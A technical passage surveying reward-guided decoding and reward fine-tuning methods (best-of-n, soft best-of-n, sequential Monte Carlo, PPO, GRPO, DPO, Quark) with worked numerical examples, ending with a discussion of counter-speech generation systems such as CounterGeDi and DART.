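Many papers use the formula in the last column as the KL divergence of best-of-n. It is exact when the base model never gives the same reply twice. In that case, the share u of base-model replies that a draft scores higher than is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a draft at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this multiplier is log n + (n−1) log u, and the KL is its average over the winning drafts. Since log u averages −1/n over those drafts, the KL is log n − (n−1)/n.

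Beirami and colleagues prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In the example, every value of u from 0 to 0.5 gives reply A, "You are an idiot". The formula counts a preference for the top of that range over the bottom as movement away from the base model, even though the text is the same, so it overestimates the KL when replies can repeat. With two equally likely replies, the actual KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as more replies are sampled.

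The gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely reply, so the formula is nearly exact for long texts and moderate n. It is less accurate for questions with one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, an open Google model, for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n = 20. Charts that rely on it can therefore make best-of-n look further from the base model than it is.

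Best-of-4 comes close to the target p∗ at β = 1, which has a mean score of 1.76 at a KL of 0.53. Best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the scores, so it does not match the target. If D scored 30 instead of 3, p∗ would put nearly all its probability on D, but best-of-4 would choose D as often as before.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show that best-of-n is the optimum of a penalised objective with a different reward. Apart from a small correction for repeats, this reward is log F(y), and β is 1/(n−1). The logarithm penalises the worst replies heavily but rewards the best replies only slightly more than good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this reward is harder to exploit than the raw score.

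### How many replies to draw

Each extra draft raises the mean score by less than the one before. In the table, the first three extra drafts raise it by 0.96, while the 48 added between n = 16 and n = 64 raise it by 0.43. Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected reply scores higher than a fresh base-model reply at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is 80 per cent at n = 4 and 98 per cent at n = 64.

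Zhu and colleagues measured the gain in 1,500 simulated conversations, with a second model predicting whether each user would return to the chatbot. Selection raised the predicted return rate by 1.00 percentage point at n = 2 and by 3.74 points at n = 64, or about 0.55 points for each doubling of n. The gain had not levelled off by n = 64, but the last half-point required 32 extra drafts per reply. The result comes from the company itself and depends on both the simulator and the predictor.

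Selection also can't return a reply that the base model never samples. D has a base probability of 0.05, so 20 drafts miss it 36 per cent of the time. If a model gives the same insult 97 per cent of the time, best-of-4 returns it 89 per cent of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

Lack of variety is a practical problem because training a model to follow instructions often narrows its output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that models' stories varied much less in meaning after this training than before it, even when the prompt asked for several different ones. The larger trained models' stories usually varied least. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of variety through 13 models of the open Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. It found that the narrowing was in the models' weights, and that the same training method narrowed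 the output by different amounts depending on the data.

A larger n also makes the scorer more likely to pick a reply it has overrated. Schweisthal and colleagues tested three base models on school maths problems and found that the winning reply's score kept rising with n, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The operator therefore can't choose n from the score alone.

Their remedy is to estimate the real outcome at each n from a log of single replies and their results. Best-of-n makes a reply y about n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the base model does, where F(y) is the fraction of base-model replies that score no higher than y, estimated from extra samples. The method weights each logged result by that factor. At n = 8, a reply at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8, and a median reply 0.06. One version of the method keeps n = 1 unless the data support an improvement.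 For counter-speech, the log could contain past replies and whether each thread calmed down.

Theorists disagree about how good best-of-n is when the scorer is imperfect, partly because they measure success differently. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the loss of true reward grows at least in proportion to the scorer's error times the square root of n. Sriraman and Block (2026) use the win rate in pairwise comparisons, and prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by that measure under mild conditions. An operator who worries about a few disastrous replies has more reason to measure lost reward, since a win rate doesn't reflect how much worse the losing replies are.

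If saving computation matters more than staying close to the base model, the program can instead draw replies until one passes a threshold. With a threshold of 2 in the example, this takes five replies on average and gives a mean score of 2.25 at a KL of 1.61. Best-of-9 takes nine replies and gives a mean score of 2.23 at a KL of 1.21. Beirami and colleagues found that this trade-off holds in general.

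### Choosing less strictly

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) changes only the last step. Soft best-of-n picks draft i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is its score and λ is a positive number set by the operator, instead of always returning the top draft. If the drafts are A, A, B and C and λ = 1, it returns C 61 per cent of the time, B 22 per cent and A 17 per cent.

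This becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero and approaches the base model as λ grows. For a fixed λ, drawing more replies brings the output closer to p∗ with β = λ. Verdun and colleagues prove that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

For the four replies, soft best-of-4 at λ = 1 has a mean score of 1.31 at a KL of 0.180, close to the minimum of 0.175 for that mean. Ordinary best-of-4 has a higher mean, 1.71, but its KL is 0.57, compared with a minimum of 0.48. Neither method can return D 29 per cent of the time, as the target requires, because D appears in only 18.5 per cent of sets of four drafts.

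### Selecting block by block

Whole-reply selection becomes inefficient for long texts because choosing a draft means keeping its bad parts along with its good ones. Verdun and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model in which the parts are independent and the score is their average. Suppose a reply has ten sentences and each is good with probability one half. The best of four complete drafts has 6.6 good sentences on average. Writing four versions of each sentence and keeping the best gives 9.4, and both methods generate 40 sentences. Real sentences depend on one another, so the actual advantage will differ, and selecting by sentence requires a scorer that works on unfinished text.

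One method in Mudgal and colleagues' Controlled Decoding samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and repeats until the reply ends. The user can start reading after the first block. In an experiment that rewarded longer replies, sampling six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50.

Length is easy to score. When the reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness instead, block selection improved on the base model but did not match best-of-n. One likely reason is that the scorers for unfinished text were less accurate. Even on complete replies, they picked the preferred reply in a pair 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the original reward model. Larger blocks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL, up to the largest size tested, 32 tokens.

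*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested scoring each candidate by the worst of several rewards. On 256-token replies, choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block beat best-of-16. However, each block adds its own KL divergence from the base model, and Mudgal and colleagues' upper bound on the total is the best-of-K formula times the number of blocks. For 16 blocks with K = 4, the bound is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Some of the gain from block selection may therefore come from moving further from the base model.

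### Keeping several drafts alive

Block selection discards all but one candidate at each step, so an early mistake is permanent. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps K partial replies going at once. In the simplest form that Zhao and colleagues describe, each step has three parts:

1. The base model adds a token to each partial reply.
2. The program weights each partial reply by its estimated V after the token divided by its estimated V before.
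3. It draws K partial replies from the current set in proportion to these weights, so promising ones may be copied and poor ones dropped.

When the replies are complete, the last weight uses the actual score instead of an estimate. Suppose that two of the four drafts in the example begin with "You" and two with "That". Their values of V are 2.735 and 4.275, so each draft in the next set begins with "That" with probability 0.61, and usually one or two of the four begin with "You".

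Without the third part, the method reduces to soft best-of-n with λ = β. Zhao and colleagues' method can also use the token-by-token rule instead of the base model in the first part, which usually reduces the number of drafts needed. With a single draft, that version is ordinary guided decoding. Unlike guided decoding, sequential Monte Carlo can correct errors in V, because the final weights include the actual score. Given enough drafts, the output still follows p∗.

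With few drafts, copying can leave the program with near-duplicates. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) therefore resamples only when the effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights, falls below a threshold. In the example, the effective sample size is 3.8 out of 4, so there is little reason to resample. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found on maths problems that overconfident scorers make the drafts converge too early, and that keeping more variety improves results.

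Generating more drafts may not solve this without much more compute. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves accuracy guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo under certain conditions, but also proves a fundamental limit that applies to every method of this type.

### Training the selection into the model

Selection can also produce training data. In best-of-n distillation, developers train a model to write in one draft the kind of reply that would have been selected from n drafts, which removes the extra computation per reply. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the selected replies.

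Sessa and colleagues' BOND instead combines two objectives. The first trains the model to imitate the winners, which encourages it to cover everything that best-of-n might return. The second uses reinforcement learning with the log F(y) reward, which concentrates the model on replies that best-of-n returns often. On a summarisation task, weighting the two equally brought the model close to best-of-8, as measured by the KL divergence in both directions.

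BOND can reach large values of n with few samples because best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 model is the same as best-of-4. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. In practice, the comparison model is a moving average of the model in training, and each prompt needs only two samples from the comparison model and one from the model in training. On Gemma 7B, BOND gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than ordinary penalised reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

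A distilled model may not behave like the selection it learned from. Zhu and colleagues trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. In simulation, the versions trained with a penalty for departing from the starting model had a higher predicted return rate than best-of-n, while fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring candidates produced a lower one. Best-of-n had made simulated users agree with the chatbot more often, but training either lowered that rate or left it unchanged.

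They also optimised the same score with reinforcement learning on fresh samples from the model. This took about 17 times as much computing time as one of the distillation methods, and the chatbot's turns grew from 116 to 253 words without much added content. Zhu and colleagues suggest that distillation stays closer to what the starting model already writes, because its training pairs contain only that model's replies.

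Distillation turns a guided-decoding method into a form of reward training, and developers can also combine guided decoding with reward training. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains a model to raise the score of the best of its n replies, and still selects the best reply when the model is used. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained this way learns to mix its best replies with more varied ones, and that the variety matters more as n grows. Training for the score of a single reply does not encourage this variety.

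## Fine-tuning a model with a reward

Best-of-n distillation trains a model to imitate replies that a scorer has picked out. Reinforcement learning uses the scores more fully, making each sampled reply more or less likely according to how well it did. One training step on the comment about the neighbouring town goes like this:

1. The model in training writes a reply.
2. A reward model scores the reply.
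3. The program subtracts a penalty for distance from the base model.
4. It then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the average result for this prompt. What remains is the reply's advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the reply's tokens become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If q is the distribution of the model in training, the penalised reward in the third step is

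r(x, y) − β · log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

Its average over the model's own replies is the objective J(q) from the first section. Training starts with q equal to p, so the penalty is zero and the four replies get their plain scores, 0 to 3. The average over the model's replies is 0.75, which gives reply D an advantage of 2.25 and the insult, A, an advantage of −0.75. As D becomes more common, its penalty grows. At β = 1, D's reward falls to 3 − log 4, or 1.61, once the model writes it 20 per cent of the time. At the target distribution p∗, all four replies have a reward of exactly log Z, or 1.23, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the model.

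The usual algorithm for this loop is PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It adds a value network and a clip. The value network takes the unfinished reply and estimates the reward still to come, and this estimate is the baseline at each token. The network resembles the V of guided decoding, but it estimates an average reward instead of an average of exp(r/β), and the developer can discard it after training. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the value network is typically about as large as the model. It is also hard to train because the reward model usually scores only the last token.

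The clip matters when the program makes several updates from one batch of replies. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO therefore computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises

min [ ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ]

With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. Taking the minimum ensures that the clip never blocks the correction of a ratio that has moved the wrong way. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to older methods that enforced a limit on each update but required much more computation. The clip restrains only one round of updates, and the model can still move far from where it started over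 many small rounds, so PPO also needs the KL penalty.

### Comparing replies within a group

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced to avoid the value network. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the group's own average is the baseline:

advantage of reply i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

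Suppose four replies score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. The advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training therefore makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely, and does not directly change the probability of the middle two.

If all four replies score 1, every difference from the mean is zero, so only the KL penalty changes the weights. When a model nearly always gives the same reply, most of its groups provide no reward signal.

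Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. This is harmless when a program checks answers to maths problems, but a learned calmness score could easily differ by 0.01 through noise alone.

According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two large models in memory instead of three, the model in training and the base model, not counting whatever does the scoring. But it usually needs many more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question with β = 0.04, and training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

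GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. This looks like bookkeeping, but Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that it changes the objective. The gradient of GRPO's usual penalty is that of KL(p ‖ q) at each token, the opposite direction from the KL(q ‖ p) in J(q). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a penalty in that direction:

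q(y | x) = β · p(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we treat each of the four replies as a single token and leave out the division by the standard deviation, λ is 3.09 at β = 1. Replies A to D then have probabilities of 0.16, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.56, whereas p∗ gives them 0.15, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.29. A model trained with standard GRPO is therefore not quite an approximation of the posterior that guided decoding samples from, even with the same scorer and the same β.

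### Learning from pairs and from the best samples

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train toward p∗ without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, DPO, starts from pairs of replies to the same prompt, of which people preferred y⁺ and rejected y⁻. The standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices assumes that

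P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first section rearranged the formula for p∗ into r = β log(p∗/p) + β log Z(x). Subtracting this expression for y⁻ from the one for y⁺ removes Z(x), which nobody can compute for real text, because both replies answer the same prompt. Putting the model in training, q, in place of p∗ gives a loss that contains only probabilities the program can compute:

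loss = −log σ( β log [q(y⁺ | x)/p(y⁺ | x)] − β log [q(y⁻ | x)/p(y⁻ | x)] )

If D is the preferred reply and A the rejected one, the two logarithms are zero before training and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. At p∗ with β = 1, the logarithms differ by 1.77 − (−1.23), or 3, which is also the difference between the two scores. If 95 per cent of people prefer D, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a difference of 3, the average loss is lowest when the logarithms differ by 3. But if everyone in the data prefers D, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and β no longer sets a stopping point.

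The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, so it can fall while both replies become less likely and probability moves to replies that nobody has judged. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

Filtered fine-tuning is simpler still. It works like the simplest best-of-n distillation, except that the model learns from every reply with a reward above a threshold. With a threshold of 2, only C and D remain, in the same three-to-one ratio as in the base model. This removes the insult, but it doesn't favour D over C, and the model learns nothing from the rejected replies.

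*DeepSeekMath* compared versions of this method on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Sampling answers from the model as it trained worked much better than sampling them from the starting model, mostly late in training, when the two models differed more. GRPO did better still, which the paper attributes to its penalising bad answers and weighting good ones by their scores.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) keeps low-scoring replies but labels them. It sorts all replies by reward into five equal groups and puts a token in front of each one to mark its group. It then trains the model, with a KL penalty, to write each reply given its token. It always supplies the top group's token when collecting new replies and when the trained model is in use.

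For the four replies, the top fifth of the base model's output consists of all the C's and D's. Without the penalty, the first round would teach the model to write C 75 per cent of the time and D 25 per cent. If an equal number of new samples then joins the pool, D makes up 75 per cent of the new top fifth. Two rounds would therefore raise D's share from 5 to 75 per cent, which is a large shift for the penalty to limit.

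On the toxicity test that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts, Lu and colleagues' method, Quark, cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52 to 3.5 per cent, while PPO cut it to 4.4 per cent. Quark also had lower perplexity, 12.5 against 14.3. Both methods trained on scores from Perspective API, the same classifier used to evaluate them, so the automatic toxicity figures overstate how well both work. When people compared the two systems' texts, they picked each system's text as less toxic 12 per cent of the time.

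### One score for many tokens and turns

A single score for a whole reply doesn't show which words were responsible for it, a problem called credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so in reply D, "I'm sorry" gets as much credit as "there". Over many samples this roughly evens out, since a word that makes no difference appears in good and bad replies alike, but long texts need many samples to average out the noise. PPO's value network can assign credit more precisely, because its estimate should rise sharply at the token that makes a high score more likely.

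De-escalation makes the problem harder because the result may only show after several turns. Someone has to answer the model during training, and a person can't do that for hundreds of thousands of conversations. Developers therefore use a simulated partner, usually a second language model instructed to play the author of the hostile comment. The partner responds to each reply, and the scorer rates the conversation when it ends.

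Training has to exclude the partner's words from the weight update, or the model would also learn to produce them. *CriticSearch* (2025) does this for agents that use a search engine, updating the model only on its own reasoning, queries and answers, and not on the search results.

If a scorer can judge single turns, the program can assign credit turn by turn. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that normalises the scores of all steps in the group, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and the later ones. For example, the model might be calm and then rude in one two-turn conversation, scoring 1 and 0, and rude and then calm in another, scoring 0 and 1. The totals are equal, so comparing them gives no training signal. The normalised step scores are +1, −1 and −1, +1. The rude second turn therefore gets an advantage of −1 and the calm second turn +1, while both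 first turns get 0 because the second turn's score cancels their own. Training with step scores worked better than training with final scores on the paper's maths tests, where judging a step is probably easier than judging one turn of an argument.

If no scorer rates individual turns, the program can have the model write several replies at the same point in a conversation and have the simulated partner continue the conversation from each one to the end. The conversations are identical up to that point, so differences in the final score come from the reply and from chance in what follows. Running several continuations per reply would reduce the effect of chance, but each one requires another simulated conversation. The accuracy of the credit given to each reply also depends on how closely the simulated partner resembles the people it stands in for.

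### Loss of variety

The most common complaint about reward-trained models is that their outputs vary little in content or wording. This is partly due to the target distribution that training aims for. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to define a target with a single peak.

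Equal rewards have this effect because the tilt doesn't change the relative odds of replies with the same reward. If two calm replies both score 3 and one is ten times as likely as the other under the base model, it is also ten times as likely under the target, at every β. Adding β log 10 to the rarer reply's reward would make them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues also make small changes to the rewards, and they report that this improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate molecules.

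A small β also magnifies trivial differences in reward. At β = 0.04, scoring 0.1 higher multiplies a reply's odds under p∗ by 12. If the KL penalty is reversed, the collapse still happens, but at a smaller β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that, under the reversed penalty, the best-rewarded strategy still takes nearly all the probability once its lead is large enough relative to β. Among the four replies, D reaches a probability of 90 per cent at β = 0.30 with the usual penalty and at β = 0.22 with the reversed one.

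*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only restrains. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards. The four replies would then have probabilities of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the model would still sometimes produce B, which is only adequate.

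Measurements on full-sized models make it less clear what causes the loss of diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning after each training stage for three lines of Olmo 3. The Think line was first trained to imitate reasoning traces from two teacher models. The Instruct line started from that checkpoint and was trained on more varied examples. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

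| Line | Change after imitation | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no such stage) | (no such stage) | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Imitating examples caused most of the loss, and reinforcement learning caused little on average, even though these runs used no KL penalty. Losses on some tasks were still large. On school maths problems, where the reward directly favours one dominant solution, reinforcement learning removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety in the Instruct line. A counter-speech system trained and used on the same narrow task may be closer to that case than to the average.

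In the same experiment, the Think model repeated a template when writing stories, telling much the same story in different words. Its wording was more varied than the base model's, with a vocabulary measure rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Yet a judging model preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half its comparisons, since none of its rewards concerned stories.

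Training is meant to remove bad replies, so some loss of variety is intended. When the researchers counted only correct outputs, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions and 38 per cent remained on a set of programming problems.

A developer can easily miss the narrowing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes runs in which the reward rises, the KL divergence settles and each output scores well on its own, because the collapsed outputs are good by those measures. The developer can see the template only by comparing several replies to the same prompt, or replies to many prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an earlier finding that PPO reduced the variety of summaries both for a single prompt and across prompts. For counter-speech, sameness across prompts could be the worse problem, since regular readers of a forum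 would see the same reply under every hostile comment.

### Penalty strength and starting model

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In the stable configurations, accuracy was higher when β was lower. That result depends on a reward that checks each answer against the correct one. A calmness score can be wrong, which gives a developer more reason to stay close to the base model.

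Where the penalty was applied mattered as much as its size. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as PPO does, gave better results than GRPO's penalty. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6 per cent higher in relative terms on maths and 19 per cent higher on science questions outside its training. Llama's gains were 16 and 4 per cent. Putting the log ratio in the loss instead cancels its effect on average and leaves only noise. With that version, Qwen became unstable at two of the four values of β and Llama at three. Putting GRPO's estimate in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β.

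Omitting the penalty is risky when sampling and training run in parallel, which means the replies come from versions of the model several updates old. In this setup, Shah and colleagues found that even a small penalty (β = 0.005) could stabilize runs that were unstable without one.

The same training can also have opposite effects on different starting models. The Olmo 3 Think and Instruct lines went through the same reinforcement-learning stage, but it slightly increased variety in Think and reduced it in Instruct. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suggests that Think had already lost so much variety that further training could only increase it. A value of β or a training recipe that works for one model is therefore a weak guide to what will work for another.

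### Learning what the base model rarely does

A reward-trained model needs no extra computation when it generates text. This advantage over best-of-n is largest for rare behaviour. If the base model produces a certain kind of calm reply once in a thousand drafts, best-of-n would need an average of about a thousand drafts for each such reply.

Training can gradually make a rare kind of reply more common. At first, a group of 64 samples contains such a reply only 6 per cent of the time. Each time one appears and scores well, training makes such replies more likely, and once they make up one reply in 50, 73 per cent of groups contain one. The increase can be large. In Lu and colleagues' sentiment test, on 2,500 prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, training with Quark produced positive continuations 47 per cent of the time and training with PPO 43 per cent.

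Sentiment is an easy case, because GPT-2 writes positive text readily enough after other prompts. On maths problems, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the majority answer among several samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. Training had made the model more reliable at producing correct answers it could already find. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the chance of at least one correct answer often falls while single-attempt accuracy rises, and that models often lose earlier skills.

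*SAGE* (2026) traces the limit to the multiplication in p∗, which suppresses what the base model seldom does. In theory, a big enough reward can overcome a small base probability. At β = 0.3, a reply with a base probability of one in 10,000 that scores three points above everything else would have a probability of 0.69. But a group of 64 samples from the base model would include it less than 1 per cent of the time, and training can't reinforce a reply that the model never writes. One way round this is to supply the first examples. Quark's pool of samples, for instance, can start with text from any source, including calm replies written by people.

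## Counter-speech systems of both kinds

People have written tens of thousands of replies to hateful messages for research. Most counter-speech systems start by fine-tuning a language model on these messages and replies to imitate the human responses. Guided decoding or reward training then steers the model toward more specific goals, such as being polite or drawing a milder answer.

| Dataset | Hateful messages | Message-reply pairs | Writers of the replies |
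|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN (English part) | 408 | 3,864 | Staff of organisations that counter online hate |
| Reddit | 5,257 | 14,223 | Crowd workers |
| Gab | 14,614 | 41,580 | Crowd workers |
| IntentCONANv2 | 3,488 | 13,952 | Briefed annotators |

The counts for the first three come from Saha and colleagues. CONAN's hateful messages are synthetic, while the Reddit and Gab messages come from the sites themselves. An expansion called IntentCONAN labelled each reply with its intent. In *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it as IntentCONANv2, which has four replies to every message: one informative, one questioning, one denouncing and one positive. They dropped humour because it tended to produce vague or offensive replies. They also raised the average length from 26 to 41 tokens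 because they thought a longer reply counters more of the message.

*Counterspeech the ultimate shield! Multi-Conditioned Counterspeech Generation through Attributed Prefix Learning* (Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty, 2025) introduces the latest version, MultiCONAN. It labels each reply in IntentCONANv2 with one of five emotions: anger, disgust, joy, sadness or surprise. Some combinations are very rare. Only 11 of the roughly 3,500 positive replies are labelled "surprise".

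The writers composed their replies for the datasets, so the data don't show how the person who wrote a hateful message would have reacted. A model can learn from these replies what counter-speech looks like, but it needs another source to learn which replies calm people.

### Steering for tone

CounterGeDi (Saha et al., 2022) steers the tone of counter-speech. Its base model is DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model trained on Reddit conversations and then fine-tuned on CONAN, Reddit or Gab. Six GeDi discriminators, each a separate GPT-2 model, can reweight the base model's next-token probabilities. There is one each for politeness, toxicity, joy, anger, sadness and fear, and the system reverses the toxicity discriminator to favour non-toxic text.

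The discriminators take only the reply as input, so they can't detect whether it answers the hateful message. They were also trained on other kinds of text. The politeness discriminator, for instance, was trained on 1.39 million posts graded on a nine-level politeness scale, with only the top level counted as polite. On test data, the toxicity discriminator scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the others scored at least 0.93.

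Saha and colleagues measured the results with separate classifiers and asked five annotators to rate a sample. Each cell below gives unsteered DialoGPT's score, then the score after steering for that attribute.

| Attribute and judge | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, classifier (0–7) | 3.91 → 4.54 | 5.24 → 6.05 | 5.14 → 6.11 |
| Politeness, people (0–5) | 0.59 → 2.00 | 2.66 → 3.50 | 2.17 → 3.21 |
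| Joy, classifier (0–1) | 0.18 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.77 |
| Joy, people (0–5) | 2.50 → 1.00 | 2.50 → 3.33 | 2.50 → 2.92 |

Both human raters and the classifier scored the steered replies as more polite. For joy on CONAN, however, the classifier's score nearly doubled while the human rating fell by more than half. The human ratings cover only 20 sets of replies per attribute and dataset, with two annotators per reply, so any single figure is uncertain.

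A joyful reply can also be useless as counter-speech if it doesn't challenge the comment it answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reply to a comment containing a slur against disabled people is "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather".

Steering for several attributes at once worked when the attributes were compatible. Combining joy, politeness and low toxicity raised the joy score on CONAN further, from 0.34 to 0.49, although politeness was lower than when the system steered for politeness alone. Replacing joy with anger produced replies that were less polite than the unsteered model's (3.06 against 3.91) and no angrier (0.08 against 0.09). Removing the toxicity discriminator from these combinations lowered the non-toxicity score by only 1 or 2 per cent.

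Steering hardly changed how closely the replies resembled the human ones, and usually made them slightly less fluent. The tests didn't measure whether a polite or joyful reply makes the next message less hateful.

### Predicting the next message

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-Aware and Hate-Mitigating Counterspeech Generation via Dual-Discriminator Guided LLMs*, tried to steer directly toward replies that make the hater's next message less hateful. Their system, DART, has one discriminator that predicts whether a reply will have this effect and another for intent.

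Because the datasets contain no next messages, DART's developers simulate them. They prompt Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without the usual safety training, to play the author of the hateful message and answer each human-written reply several times. They then compute the hate intensity H of every message as a weighted average of two numbers. One is a classifier's probability that the text is hate speech, and the other is the sum of the scores of any words that appear in a lexicon of 2,895 hateful words. The hate mitigation of a reply y to a message x is

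ΔH = H(x) − (average H of the simulated answers to y)

In the paper's example, the message "Gay men are a danger to children" has an intensity of 0.712. After an informative reply that studies have found no such link, the simulated hater apologises, with an intensity of 0.116, so the mitigation is 0.712 − 0.116 = 0.596. After a denouncing reply that the generalisation is unfair, the simulated hater repeats the claim at an intensity of 0.570, so the mitigation is only 0.142.

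Replies above an upper threshold count as effective and replies below a lower one as ineffective. As in FUDGE, every beginning of a reply becomes a training example with the whole reply's label. The discriminator reads the prompt, the text so far and a candidate token, and returns a score. Its training loss is

loss = λ − (mean score of effective beginnings − mean score of ineffective beginnings)

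where λ is a positive constant called the margin. In an ordinary margin loss, the loss is zero once the gap between the two means exceeds λ, and training stops widening it. The formula in the paper has no such floor. With λ = 1, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a gap of 5 gives a loss of −4, so a wider gap is always better and λ has no effect on what the model learns.

This makes DART's score a poor estimate of V, the quantity used in the exact token-by-token rule. For example, if an opening ends well six times in ten, FUDGE's classifier learns that probability. Under DART's loss, if effective and ineffective openings are equally common, the opening's score keeps rising during training, as it would for an opening that always ends well, but more slowly. The scores therefore rank openings but have no natural scale, so DART has to normalise them before use.

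The intent discriminators use the same loss. There is one for each of five intents: informative, denouncing, questioning, positive and humorous. Their training data combine CONAN with a later dataset, Multi-Target CONAN, and ChatGPT labelled the intents of the added replies. At each step, DART samples a pool of candidate tokens from the base model, a fine-tuned LLaMA2-chat, and keeps the one with the highest joint score:

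score(t) = a · log p(t | x, s) + b · M(x, s, t) + c · I(x, s, t)

Here, s is the reply so far, M is the normalised hate-mitigation score, I is the normalised intent score, and a, b and c are weights. The paper's version of the formula leaves the candidate token t out of M and I. As written, it would add the same amount to every candidate, so only the base model's scores would affect the choice. The omission is probably a slip, because the discriminators' definition does include the candidate. GeDi and FUDGE sample from a reweighted distribution, whereas DART's step is closer to best-of-n applied to single tokens.

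### Results with a simulated hater

Wang and colleagues tested all the systems with the same simulated hater that had labelled the training data. They then retested four of the systems with three other versions of the hater: one told to be easily persuaded, one told to be stubborn, and one that used a larger model with 30 billion parameters.

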